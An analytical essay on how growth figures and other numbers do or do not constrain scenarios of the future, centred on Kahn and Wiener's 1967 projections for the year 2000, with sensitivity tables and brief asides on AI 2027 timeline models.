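# The numbers behind scenarios of the future: from GNP projections to AI timelines and takeoff models

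## What would it mean for numbers to constrain a story about the future?

A scenario is a detailed written account of how events could unfold, step by step. Unlike a forecaster, a scenario writer doesn't have to say how likely the events are, and may well think the whole sequence improbable. Many scenarios nevertheless include figures, such as growth rates, populations and dates. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, based their picture of the year 2000 on projections of population and output. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal, describes AI 2027 as a short story told month by month, but the scenario also came with statistical models of when AI would reach certain abilities.

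In their essay in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Kahn and Wiener wrote that variables such as population and gross national product (GNP, the yearly output of a country's residents) tend "both to furnish and to constrain" what is possible for a society. Any figure can furnish a story by giving the writer something to describe. A figure constrains the story only if there is some event that the writer cannot include without giving up the figure. For example, a railway timetable constrains a detective novel if the suspect could not have reached the house before the 9.15 came in. Even an accurate timetable doesn't constrain the novel if no alibi depends on the trains.

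### Trends, causes and wishes

The same issue of Daedalus contains the transcript of a meeting in October 1965, where the Academy's Commission on the Year 2000 argued about how to think thirty-five years ahead. The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired the meeting. Near the end, the oceanographer Roger Revelle sorted forecasting into three levels and used carbon dioxide to show how they differ.

The lowest level is extrapolation, which carries a measured trend forward at a chosen rate of growth. The carbon dioxide content of the air was rising by about a quarter of a percent a year, and Revelle projected that by 2000 the air would hold about 25% more of it than in 1900. That projection requires no theory of the atmosphere. The next level is the causal model, which derives a result from assumed relationships between quantities. Revelle said the extra carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by a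 few tenths of a degree on one set of assumptions and by three or four degrees on another. The top level concerns what people want. Someone who wants the climate to stay as it was has to look for countermeasures, and the forecast becomes a plan, limited to what is possible.

The causal model's answer is much vaguer here, which is a strength, because an extrapolation also depends on causes but doesn't state them. Revelle pointed out that the carbon dioxide trend resulted from burning fuel, which resulted from economic growth, so even the simple projection assumed that the whole economy would continue as before.

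Revelle also gave an example of readers forgetting such assumptions. In 1935 a federal planning body projected 165 million Americans by 1990, but there were already 190 million by 1965. The man who organised the work had warned that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. According to Revelle, everybody accepted the figure and ignored the condition.

Most forecasting, Bell told the meeting, is simple extrapolation. Bell had taken part in Futuribles, a Paris project that published studies of possible futures, and said that its members came to distrust extrapolation for anything but "the barest kind of baseline". People in 2000 could compare such a baseline with what had happened and ask what had intervened. But the economist Wassily Leontief gave a good reason not to use extrapolation for more than that. If each person in the room projected the trends of their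 own field, he said, the group would find that those trends could not all coexist. According to Bell's summary of the meeting, forecasting models combine several series in one set of equations, so that a conflict between them at least shows up. A scenario writer then has to decide what must change to resolve it.

### Compound growth and three shapes of curve

Small differences in growth rate lead to large differences in outcome over the span of a typical scenario, because each year's growth enlarges the base for the next. Something that grows by 2% a year roughly doubles in 35 years. At 5% a year, it grows to about 5.5 times its original size, almost three times as large as at 2%.

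Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at the 1965 meeting, relied on this arithmetic. He said growth of 4% a year could easily quadruple world income by 2000, from $1,800 billion to $7,200 billion. Population would double over the same period, from a little over three billion to six billion. Average income per head would therefore double, from $600 to $1,200.

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. Two other shapes arise when the percentage changes as the quantity grows.

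If percentage growth falls as the quantity nears some ceiling, the result is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. College attendance had to follow such a curve. By Bell's figures, the share of young Americans who went to college tripled from 14% in 1939 to 42% in 1965, and another tripling would have put it at 126%. Most ceilings are less obvious than 100%, though. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so a forecaster who has only that part cannot tell from the data where the ceiling is.

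If the percentage rises instead, growth is superexponential: each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. The doublings last 6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86, and so on without end. Their sum does have an end:

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into five years. The first ten take 39 months and multiply the quantity about a thousandfold. The next ten take less than 14 months, and the ten after that less than five. The formula gives infinity at month 60, whereas a steady six-month doubling would by then have produced about a thousandfold increase.

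No population or economy becomes infinite, so a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date must fail by then, and it can fail much sooner. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a superexponential curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times the curve implied, which were about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, and Time magazine's report on it already noted that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite.

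The formula did better than the joke suggests. Its projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs. After that they diverged from the actual population, which was a little over eight billion on the predicted day. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Revelle had raised this point in the Daedalus discussion. He argued that because fewer infants were dying, families in many poorer countries already felt a need to limit their size, and that a marked fall in birth rates now depended mainly on getting knowledge and equipment to them. Deutsch doubted that peasant families in Asia and Africa would change their habits before 2000, but Revelle's argument about why people have children was a better guide to where the curve would bend than twenty centuries of data.

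### Parameters and how to vary them

A parameter is a number that somebody must set before a model can run. Deutsch's calculation has two that matter, the growth rate and the population in 2000, and the participants disagreed about the population. Bell presented a study by the research organisation RAND that put it at 5.1 billion. Deutsch assumed six billion, and Fred Iklé, another member of the Commission, thought seven or eight billion more likely.

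Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's parameters to see how much the result changes. The table shows this for Deutsch's calculation. Each case starts from the same $1,800 billion and runs for 35 years, and the result is average world income per head in 2000, rounded to the nearest $50.

| Population in 2000 | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 4% a year | Growth of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
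| 5.1 billion | $700 | $1,400 | $1,950 |
| 6 billion | $600 | $1,200 | $1,650 |
| 8 billion | $450 | $900 | $1,250 |

With 2% growth, the average person in 2000 is exactly as rich as in 1965 if the population is six billion, and a quarter poorer if it is eight billion. People become much richer on average only in the 4% and 5% columns, and Deutsch got the 4% figure by extrapolating from recent years.

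Changing one or two numbers by hand works for a sum this small. For larger models, analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws every parameter at random from a range the modeller thinks plausible, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. In the shrinking doublings example, the first doubling could last anywhere from four to eight months, and each later one could be shorter than the one before by some fixed percentage between 5% and 15%, with all values in both ranges equally likely. Half the runs would then reach infinity before month 60, and 80% would reach it between about month 38 and month 103.

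That is partly a candid statement of uncertainty, but every run reaches infinity because the modeller chose a kind of curve that always does. Runs that used exponential growth would never have reached it. Monte Carlo simulation reflects uncertainty about the parameter values, but not about the equation unless the modeller includes that too. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years had the same weakness, because it described how precisely the data determined the date if the curve was right.

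### Four tests

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and warns against treating them as point estimates to optimise around. It notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. On this view, a scenario can be useful even if its numbers don't constrain it. That may be right, but numbers that don't constrain a story give readers no more reason to believe it. The report itself calls for sensitivity analyses of the influential AI models and systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes. Four questions help to tell whether a number constrains a story, which is a narrower matter than whether the story will come true.

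*Did the number come before the plot?* Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, told the Commission how the Democrats had written two party platforms. The 1960 platform was a list of ideas, and its drafters brushed aside questions about cost. In 1964 the drafters had economic projections that left about $5.5 billion a year to spend, and they wrote a platform to fit. At the same meeting, Kahn recommended the reverse order, starting with a picture of the year 2000 and then asking how the world got there. An author can do that honestly by dropping the picture if no plausible path leads to it. A plot that came first is therefore grounds for suspicion but not proof of dishonesty.

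*Does changing the number within its plausible range change an event in the story?* A change in another figure is not enough. Deutsch expected rich countries to grow content with their wealth and to devote 5%, and eventually 10%, of their income to developing the poorer ones, because he thought people fight less over money when all of them are getting richer. In the 2% column of the table, with six billion people, not everyone is getting richer, so his reason for expecting the aid no longer holds. He also expected psychiatry to merge with criminal justice, a prediction that would be the same in any cell of the table.

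*Does the number exclude a rival story?* Ithiel Pool, another political scientist at the meeting, agreed with Deutsch that the gap between rich and poor countries would be enormous, but thought it more probable that the rich would defend their position and the poor would attack it. Deutsch's figures don't rule that out, and Deutsch himself had remarked that the gap could tear the world apart. So a number can matter to one author's story, as this one did, without helping a reader choose between two stories.

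*Did the authors rewrite the story when the number changed?* This test works only for authors who keep revising their estimates, and a small revision proves little either way. Authors may also leave a story unchanged because rewriting it would take months, even though entering a new parameter takes a minute. One of the people behind AI 2027 recalled, in a discussion quoted in *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, that by a certain point it was too late to rewrite the whole scenario to happen a year later, so they published it as it was.

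## What did Kahn and Wiener project, and how did the figures enter their prose?

Kahn's first scenarios were about nuclear war, which he studied at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute in 1961. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) compares them to plot synopses for a play or film and notes that Kahn gave them no probabilities. In the mid-1960s Kahn turned to the long-term future. He and Wiener put together their book *The Year 2000* (1967) from five years of Hudson work, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from The Year 2000*, a study by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. One of Kahn's biographers called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology. The Daedalus essay came out a few months before the book and outlines the same method in 28 pages.

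### Trends, baselines and the Standard World

Kahn and Wiener started from thirteen long-running tendencies in Western society, which they grouped as the "multifold trend". They were more worldly cultures; middle-class, bureaucratic and merit-based elites; the accumulation of scientific knowledge; institutions that organise change, such as research laboratories; worldwide industrialisation; rising affluence and leisure; population growth; a shrinking share of work in farming, fishing and mining; urbanisation; literacy and education; a growing capacity for mass destruction; a faster tempo of change; and the spread of these trends to more of the world.

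Statistics exist for some items on the list, such as population and literacy, but others depend on Kahn and Wiener's reading of art and ideas. They took the first trend from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, whose word "Sensate" means worldly and empirical rather than religious or heroic.

The multifold trend's age is weak support for a 33-year forecast, because a countercurrent could have lasted from 1967 to 2000 without disproving the longer trend. In *The Year 2000*, a recorded talk at Tufts University which shares its title with the book, Kahn traced the trend back about a thousand years and expected it to last at least another thirty. He admitted that it had ebbs and flows, which he mostly ignored but which people living through them would notice. In *Daedalus*, he and Wiener counted the Reformation, Puritan England, Stalinism and Hitlerism among the currents that had run against the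 Sensate trend.

They also divided the century into thirds and asked what a forecaster in 1900 or 1933 would have expected. Their list for 1900 to 1933 includes the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of communism and the Great Depression. The next third brought another world war, mass murder, decolonisation and the Cold War. They thought hardly anyone would have predicted most of these events. Their list for the last third of the century has nothing comparable. They expected continued economic growth, a second rise of Japan, turmoil in some new nations and a possible absence of "life and death" political issues in the old ones. They also expected GNP per head to grow by between 1% and 10% a year, a range that excludes very little. Over 33 years, 1% growth makes people about 40% richer and 10% growth makes them 23 times as rich.

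Kahn and Wiener then built statistical baselines for variables such as population, literacy, GNP and energy, which they thought "furnish" and "constrain" a society's possibilities. They chose extrapolations that fitted the multifold trend and current expectations to produce a surprise-free projection, which they defined as "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility".

Such a projection need not be likely. Kahn and Wiener wrote that it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many political and technological surprises. They left war, revolution, famine, depression and economic stagnation out of the projection, along with Chinese economic growth of 10% a year, which is close to what happened from the 1980s on. They offered the projection to sceptical readers mainly as a norm for comparison and disagreement.

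A surprise-free projection also differs from what economists called a "naive projection", which simply continues current tendencies. Kahn and Wiener's naive projection for world population in 2000 was 7.2 billion. Their surprise-free projection was 6.4 billion, because it also allowed for the evidence and theory that shaped expectations at the time. The world had about 3.3 billion people in 1965, so the naive figure requires growth of roughly 2.2% a year and the surprise-free figure 1.9%, which means that a judgement that growth would be about a third of a percentage point slower lowered the projection by 800 million people.

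The book has a graph with the title "GNP and R&D: Failure of Naive Extrapolation". Spending on research and development is part of GNP, so it cannot grow faster than GNP for ever. Suppose that it starts at 3% of GNP and grows by 14% a year while GNP grows by 4%. After 38 years the country would be spending more on research than it produced. As with Bell's college figures, a forecaster can catch the mistake because a share cannot pass 100%. GNP has no such ceiling, so the same check would not reveal that somebody had projected it too high. (Kahn turned to S-shaped curves for world growth in the 1970s.)

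Kahn and Wiener built a detailed future, the Standard World, on the surprise-free projection. They acknowledged that over such a long period no particular course of events seems much more likely than another, so anyone who wants to explore predictions must to some extent "make them up". Hudson Institute kept the format in *Hudson Standard World #1*, the first of ten alternative projections for 1975 to 2000, which offered a surprise-free baseline and told readers not to take it as a prediction.

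### "A Quantitative Scenario"

Chapter III of the book has the title "Some 'Surprise-Free' Economic Projections" and the subtitle "A Quantitative Scenario". It has 67 pages, with 31 tables and 24 graphs. The method behind a long-range projection of GNP is a multiplication:

GNP = population × share of people in work × hours per worker × output per hour

*Slichter Says Cold War Aids Economy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1949) reports an earlier forecast that shows how the factors combine. The Harvard economist Sumner Slichter predicted that American output would more than double by 1980, to over $550 billion. He assumed a population of about 175 million, an unchanged share of people in work, working hours a quarter shorter, and output per hour that kept growing at the rate of past generations. The United States had about 149 million people in 1949, so on his assumptions total hours of work would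 fall by about 12%. For output to double, output per hour would have to rise to about 2.3 times its 1949 level, or by 2.7% a year for 31 years. All of the growth in Slichter's forecast therefore came from output per hour, which he extrapolated from the past.

Kahn and Wiener divided the factors behind GNP more finely. They projected the American population by age, the labour force by age and sex, the share of each group in work, the level of unemployment, and weekly working hours. They drew one graph of what it would take to reach a high GNP in 2000 and another for a low one.

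American GNP in 1965 was about $692 billion, or $3,560 for each of some 195 million people. In Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener gave a range for 2000 from less than $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, which implies growth of about 2.2% to 5.1% a year. Their best estimate was close to the top of the range. If the population reached 320 million, as in their table of countries, and hours per worker and the share of people in work stayed the same, output per hour would have to grow by about 0.8% a year to reach the low figure and 3.7% to reach the high one.

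Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, although population growth can affect output per head. Kahn and Wiener allowed for this in a graph that plots GNP against population for the ten major powers. They drew an ellipse around each country's position in 2000 to show the range of reasonable uncertainty. The ellipses for India and China slope backwards, so that a higher GNP goes with fewer people. Kahn and Wiener drew them this way because they thought both countries were more likely to grow fast if they limited their populations. Here they went beyond extrapolation and used a very simple causal model.

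### From income to a kind of society

Kahn and Wiener used income per head, which is GNP divided by population, to turn their projections into descriptions of societies. They began from an observation by Kenneth Boulding, Peter Drucker and John Maynard Keynes, among others, that until the last two or three centuries no large society had produced more than about $200 per person a year. They marked out further income bands above that level and named each for a kind of society. The table shows the bands and the population they expected in each in 2000.

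| Kind of society | Yearly income per head (1965 dollars) | People in 2000 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postindustrial | about $4,000 to $16,000 | 1,295 million | United States, Japan, West Germany, Soviet Union |
| Mass-consumption | about $1,500 to $4,000 | 620 million | Spain, Turkey, Mexico, South Korea |
| Industrial | $600 to $1,500 | 500 million | parts of Latin America, the Arab world and Asia |
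| Partially industrialised (six large countries) | $200 to $600 | 3,100 million | China, India, Brazil, Nigeria |
| Preindustrial, or small and partially industrialised | $50 to $600 | 750 million | most of Africa, the rest of Asia |

The names convey far more than the dollar figures. Calling a country "postindustrial" leads readers to expect particular kinds of jobs, values and schools, as well as the wealth implied by $5,000 per head.

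Kahn and Wiener knew that income alone did not determine how a country should be classified. In Daedalus they remarked that Japan, with less than $1,000 per head, already looked like a mass-consumption society, while the Soviet Union, with about $1,500, seemed far from being one. They thought that $4,000 would probably be enough to make Britain or Scandinavia postindustrial, but that the Soviet Union would need more because of its ambitions for world power, West Germany because of its tradition of economic striving, and the United States because its people expected more affluence. These distinctions are sensible, but they allowed Kahn and Wiener to move the threshold for any country whose character did not seem to fit. They called their ranking of countries "rather impressionistic" and declined to defend its order in detail.

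In the talk at Tufts, Kahn changed the income thresholds for every country. He put industrial societies at $500 to $2,000 per head and postindustrial ones at ten times that, $5,000 to $20,000. He also mentioned a "post-economic" culture at another ten times, $50,000 to $200,000, which he didn't expect for another hundred years, if ever. He told the audience that income per head was useful but not the central issue.

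The bands also fit more than one description of the same world. Kahn told the audience that they might call it an island of wealth in a sea of misery, but that he preferred to say that 90% of people had broken through the old barrier. The 90% depends heavily on the six large countries, which were all still preindustrial in 1967 and where half of the world's people would live. India, for example, had about $100 per head by Kahn's figure, and its income per head had to grow 2% a year to pass $200 by 2000.

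At Tufts, Kahn also told a story about a friend whose draft of a speech for President Johnson was restricted by income projections. The draft first promised to eliminate the gap between rich and poor countries by the end of the century. No programme had any hope of doing that, so the friend changed the promise to reducing the gap. No programme could do that either, or even stop the gap from growing, so the final draft pledged to reduce the rate at which the gap increased. Kahn asked whether anyone in the audience would die on the barricades for that.

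The arithmetic supports Kahn. If India's income per head rose from $100 to $350, as Kahn thought feasible, each Indian would gain $250 a year. An American with $3,560 would gain as much in less than three years of 3% growth. Kahn and Wiener's projections for the Americas also show a widening gap. *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009) quotes the French sociologist Joffre Dumazedier, who used them to describe a difference of $2,275 per head between North and South America, growing to $5,563 by the end of the century. Given any plausible growth rates in rich and poor countries, nobody could honestly forecast that the gap would narrow by 2000. Kahn suggested promising to triple Latin American incomes, which he considered feasible.

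An essay in The New York Review of Books on the Commission's report described prediction as setting this sort of constraint, marking out the boundaries of the future instead of naming events in advance. It called the more specific predictions less plausible, and its example was Ithiel Pool's forecast that major fighting in Vietnam would peter out in about 1967, in what most objective observers would regard as a substantial American victory.

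### Leisure in the richest band

Kahn and Wiener borrowed the idea of postindustrial society from Daniel Bell. In their version, most people work in services, and many of them provide services to other services. Businesses are no longer the main source of innovation. Nobody's income falls below a certain floor, efficiency matters less, education continues through life, and people lose interest in work, achievement and the national interest. Income is about fifty times that of a preindustrial society.

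In Chapter IV of their book, Kahn and Wiener asked what life would be like in an affluent society with more leisure. They wrote about alienation, the collapse of middle-class values and what people get from work besides pay. They compared Americans with Romans and described the Stoic and Epicurean outlooks as possible responses to wealth. They also worked out how people could divide their time, including alternative patterns for a four-day and a five-day week.

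The chapter about too much leisure depends directly on working hours, one of the factors in the multiplication. Veal collected the book's figures on them. A more or less full-time American worker worked about 2,000 hours a year in the 1960s, and extrapolating the postwar trend gave 1,700 to 1,900 by 2000. But Kahn and Wiener thought it probable that people would again take more of their rising productivity as leisure, and hours could then fall well below 1,500 and possibly below 1,000. One of their scenarios has 1,600 hours. Another, for a "leisure-oriented" society, has 1,100 hours, with 147 working days a year and 218 days off.

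Veal objects that Kahn and Wiener gave no basis for expecting this change, having themselves observed that since the war people had taken very little of the increased productivity as leisure. The objection matters because the trend would not have produced the society in the chapter. A fall from 2,000 hours a year to 1,800 is worth five more weeks of holiday, which would hardly deprive people of their sense of purpose. With 218 days off a year, people would have to find something other than work to organise their lives around. Kahn and Wiener made this leisured society possible by choosing a figure for hours below their own baseline.

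They still had to show that such a society could afford its leisure. Veal infers that they assumed output per hour would grow by about 3% a year. The table applies that rate for 35 years to the 1965 American income of $3,560 per head, with the same share of people in work.

| Hours per worker in 2000 | Where the figure comes from | Income per head in 2000 (1965 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | no change from the 1960s | $10,000 |
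| 1,800 | middle of the postwar trend | $9,000 |
| 1,600 | one of the book's scenarios | $8,000 |
| 1,100 | the leisure-oriented society | $5,500 |

Even working 1,100 hours a year, people would be about 50% richer than in 1965, so the leisured society is possible at that growth rate, but people would give up almost half the income they could have had. The top of Kahn and Wiener's range for the United States was more than $15,000 per head. Americans could have both that income and 218 days off only if output per hour grew by about 6% a year, twice the rate that Veal infers.

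Dumazedier, who had written a well-known book on leisure, found such projections too linear and too optimistic. He wanted forecasts to draw on all the social sciences, since whether people choose free time or money depends on more than technology and economics. This criticism is fair for the hours figure in particular, because the multiplication gives the income for any number of hours but doesn't explain why people would choose that number.

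Elsewhere, the figures had less effect on the prose. Kahn and Wiener expected three giant urban regions to hold roughly half of all Americans by 2000. "Boswash", from Boston to Washington, would have almost a quarter of the population, "Chipitts", from Chicago to Pittsburgh, more than an eighth, and "Sansan", on the coast of California, more than a sixteenth. Each fraction is half the one before, which looks more like rounding than calculation. They then gave each region a character. Sansan would have an informal barbecue culture that people had sometimes called "wholesome degeneracy", and Boswash would have New York liberals and Boston bankers. These sketches described the regions as they already were in 1967, and the one of Sansan would be as plausible with ten million people as with forty million. But they were memorable, and The Press' *Year 2000* (1967), an article in a New Zealand newspaper,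 mentioned the three "super-cities" by name.

Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred technical innovations was similarly independent of their economic projections. They thought that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all hundred areas by 2000. The list includes pocket telephones, home computers, human hibernation and artificial moons to light battlefields. Faster growth might pay for more research, but the book's GNP figures don't help readers judge which of these innovations were more likely.

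### Eight variations with the same growth

Kahn and Wiener added eight "canonical variations" to the Standard World, all close to the surprise-free projection, and sorted them by how well countries got on. Two are more integrated worlds with arms control and political coordination, one putting stability first and the other development. Three are more inward-looking, almost as peaceful and prosperous but with little coordination. The other three are in greater disarray, troubled and violent but without a large central war. The worlds in the last two groups differ in whether communism is eroding or gaining strength, whether democratic morale holds up, and whether Europe or Japan is especially dynamic.

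These worlds would be very different to live in, yet in all of them the ten major powers grow more or less as they do in the Standard World. The ten were the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, China, Italy, Canada and India. Even in the worlds with a "dynamic" Europe or Japan, Kahn and Wiener drew no separate path for European or Japanese GNP. Their ellipses allow some variation, since a dynamic Japan could end up near the top of its range. But a reader who knew only that Japan had reached the top of its range could not tell whether the world was integrated, inward-looking or in disarray.

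Kahn and Wiener acknowledged the difficulty and explained their choice in Daedalus. They thought it reasonable to assume that an integrated world would grow faster and more equally than an inward-looking one, and an inward-looking world faster than one in disarray, but wrote that this was "not by any means inevitable".

Kahn and Wiener's history of the century strengthens the reason, because fast growth had clearly accompanied instability before. They observed that the serious instability of the first half of the century had come from Japan, Russia, Germany and Italy, the four countries closest to catching up with the leading industrial powers. Russia's GNP had grown by an average of 8% a year between 1890 and 1914, excluding the years of its war with Japan.

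But the same history also contains the strongest evidence against them. In their account, the First World War ended a period of unprecedented growth. A violent world may grow quickly for a while, but it is also more likely to have the kind of war that stops growth. Kahn and Wiener excluded this possibility from the variations by defining even the disarrayed worlds as free of large central wars. If the effect of disorder on growth is uncertain, it would have been natural to try several growth rates for each world. They used one, perhaps because holding the economy fixed makes the politics easier to compare. That is a legitimate way to organise a book, but it means the economic projections don't help in choosing between the eight worlds.

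The other common assumptions tie politics to the economy just as loosely. In every variation, trade moves freely across the seas, the old nations hardly change their borders, and most of them get their security "free" from the general stability of the world. Kahn and Wiener allowed that some scenarios within a variation would depart from these steady trends. The book's scenarios for worlds in disarray include the collapse of NATO and a nuclear exchange with its aftermath, both of which are hard to reconcile with free security.

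The projections did exclude some stories. For example, a world economy that stagnates for decades cannot follow the growth paths of the Standard World. Kahn and Wiener wrote about such an economy, and about a major depression, in a later chapter titled "Other Twenty-First Century Nightmares".

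## Would other growth rates have changed Kahn and Wiener's story?

Kahn and Wiener's range for American GNP in 2000, from $1,500 billion to $4,000 billion, corresponds to growth of 2.2% to 5.1% a year. Their central claim about the United States, that it would become postindustrial, holds at either rate.

The postindustrial band began at about $4,000 per head, and Americans already had $3,560 in 1965. Growth of 0.3% a year would have taken them to that level by 2000. An economy that grew so slowly for 35 years would count as stagnant, and stagnation was one of the surprises Kahn and Wiener left out.

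Kahn and Wiener thought that Americans would need more than $4,000, but their essay in Daedalus gives no figure. It does put postindustrial income at about fifty times preindustrial income, but the preindustrial band runs from $50 to $200, so postindustrial income could start anywhere from $2,500 to $10,000.

| Possible threshold per head (1965 dollars) | Where it comes from | Growth per head needed, 1965 to 2000 |
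|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | fifty times the bottom of the preindustrial band | none, already passed |
| $4,000 | bottom of the postindustrial band | 0.3% a year |
| $5,000 | Kahn's figure in the talk at Tufts | 1.0% a year |
| $10,000 | fifty times the top of the preindustrial band | 3.0% a year |

US real output grew by about 3.3% a year from 1965 to 2000, according to the national accounts. At that rate, Kahn and Wiener's starting figure would have grown to a GNP of roughly $2,200 billion by 2000, or $7,700 for each of 282 million people. Income per head grew by 2.2% a year, enough to pass every threshold in the table except the last. Whether the United States had become postindustrial by 2000 therefore depends on a threshold that Kahn and Wiener never fixed.

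The actual result is well inside their range, but the range was so wide that a result outside it was unlikely. Their best estimate was close to the top of the range, which was more than 80% above the actual result.

### Hours of work

The leisured society of their fourth chapter is much more sensitive to growth. Working 1,100 hours a year instead of 2,000 cuts work by 45%, so output per hour must grow by 1.7% a year just to keep income per head at its 1965 level. If output per hour grew by 0.8% a year, which matches the bottom of the GNP range, people would have 218 days off a year, but income per head would be about $2,600, a quarter less than in 1965. At 3.7%, which matches the top of the range, income per head would be $7,000, almost twice the 1965 level. The chapter's picture of affluent people with too little to do makes sense only at the higher rate.

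Working hours also needed a separate forecast. According to Veal, almost all commentators in the 1950s and 1960s assumed that hours would keep falling, and they had some reason to. Resources for the Future's *Looking into the Future* gives the working week of American manufacturing workers as about 47 hours in 1920 and 39 in 1960. The same percentage fall over the next forty years would give 32 hours a week, or about 1,600 a year with two weeks off. One of Kahn and Wiener's scenarios has the same figure, whereas the postwar trend alone gave 1,700 to 1,900. The choice of starting year therefore mattered a good deal, though neither trend comes close to 1,100 hours.

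In the end, working hours hardly changed. *Shortage of Leisure*, an encyclopedia article, cites a survey in which the average week of full-time workers rose slightly from 1970 to 2000 but stayed between 42 and 44 hours. It also cites a 1999 White House report that found American parents had 22 fewer hours a week at home than in 1969, mainly because more women had taken paid jobs. The share of Americans in work rose from about 37% in 1965 to about 49% in 2000.

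Those extra workers produced a large part of the growth in income per head. Output per worker rose by only about 60%, which a 45% cut in hours would have more than cancelled. Without the extra workers, a country that chose 1,100 hours would have been about a tenth poorer per head in 2000 than in 1965.

### Japan, the Soviet Union and China

Kahn and Wiener placed Japan first among five "large" powers, behind the two superpowers. Its GNP per head was below $1,000 in 1965, so its total GNP was at most about a seventh of America's. If American GNP grew by 4% a year, Japan would catch up in 2000 by growing at 10%, in 2017 at 8%, and only in 2067 at 6%. No other ranking in the Standard World depends so heavily on one number.

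Kahn soon took the higher rates seriously. In an extract from his book *The Emerging Japanese Super-State*, included in a 1970 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he wrote that he had come close to believing that the Japanese had discovered how to grow at a rate nobody else was likely to surpass. He thought Japan might well have the world's largest GNP late in the twentieth century or early in the twenty-first. Japan's growth averaged a little over 4% a year from 1965 to 2000, and only about 1% in the 1990s. It finished the century with the second-largest economy at market exchange rates, almost half the size of America's. The 1967 essay's "second rise of Japan" was a good forecast, unlike Kahn's bolder one of 1970.

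Japan also shows that the starting figure is a parameter. Kahn and Wiener found it odd that Japan looked like a mass-consumption society when its income per head was under $1,000, since that band began at $1,500. They were converting yen at the exchange rate. The Public Purpose's *14 Nations*, a table that compares incomes by what they buy at local prices, puts Japan at 41% of the American level in 1963. With American income at $3,560 per head, that is about $1,470, just under the threshold, which probably explains why Japan looked like a mass-consumption society.

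Kahn and Wiener expected the Soviet Union to have an early postindustrial economy by 2000. Growing from $1,500 per head to the $4,000 threshold required at least 2.8% a year, and they had said that Soviet ambitions for world power would raise the threshold further. The CIA put the 1980 average for the developed Communist countries at $4,581 per head, 41% of the American figure of $11,231. In Kahn and Wiener's figures for 1965, the Soviet Union was at 42%. The comparison is inexact because the CIA average also covers other countries, but it shows little sign of catching up. If the Soviet Union had only matched American growth until 2000, it would have reached about $3,250 in 1965 dollars, which is below the threshold.

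With slower growth, the Soviet Union could therefore have lost its label, but no growth rate in the projection could have removed the country from the table. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and by 2000 income per head in the successor states was roughly back to its mid-1960s level. Kahn and Wiener had listed East Germany and Pakistan among the new intermediate powers, and those forecasts were no better. East Pakistan became Bangladesh in 1971, and East Germany joined West Germany in 1990.

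Kahn and Wiener erred in the other direction on China, whose growth they underestimated. They put it in the partially industrialised group, with $200 to $600 per head, and treated growth of 10% a year as a surprise. The Globalist's *The U.S.-China Race*, using World Bank data, gives trend growth of nearly 10% a year from 1980. Suppose China started with $100 per head in 1965, and this figure grew by 3% a year until 1980 and then by 8.5% a year, which allows for population growth. China would have about $800 per head by 2000, enough to put it in the industrial group. Moving its 1,300 million people would cut the partially industrialised group from 3,100 million to 1,800 million and raise the industrial group from 500 million to 1,800 million. Changing China's growth rate could therefore alter the Standard World more than the whole range of American growth rates.

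### The gap between rich and poor

No plausible growth rates would have stopped the dollar gap between rich and poor countries from widening, as Kahn's friend found when drafting the speech for President Johnson. A late-1960s essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review gave the example of a poor country with $100 per head and a rich one with $2,000, both growing at 3% a year. By 2000, the poor country would have about $275 per head and the rich one $5,500, so the gap would grow from $1,900 to more than $5,000.

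The poor country would have to grow by almost 11% a year for 35 years to hold the gap in dollars at $1,900. The ratio between the two incomes depends much more on the growth rates than the gap does. It stays at twenty to one if both countries grow by 3%, but falls to ten to one if the poor country grows by 5%. On the rough figures above, China's income rose from a thirty-sixth of America's to about a tenth, while the gap in dollars doubled.

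In *The Long-Range Future of the Navy*, Carenza, McEachen and colleagues (1971), officers at the US Naval War College, wrote three scenarios for the rest of the century. The major powers withdraw into themselves in one, cooperate in another and come into conflict in the third. The officers expected growth in the developing countries to accelerate, but they assumed in all three scenarios that the gap would not close significantly, so this forecast limited what could happen in each scenario without favouring any of them.

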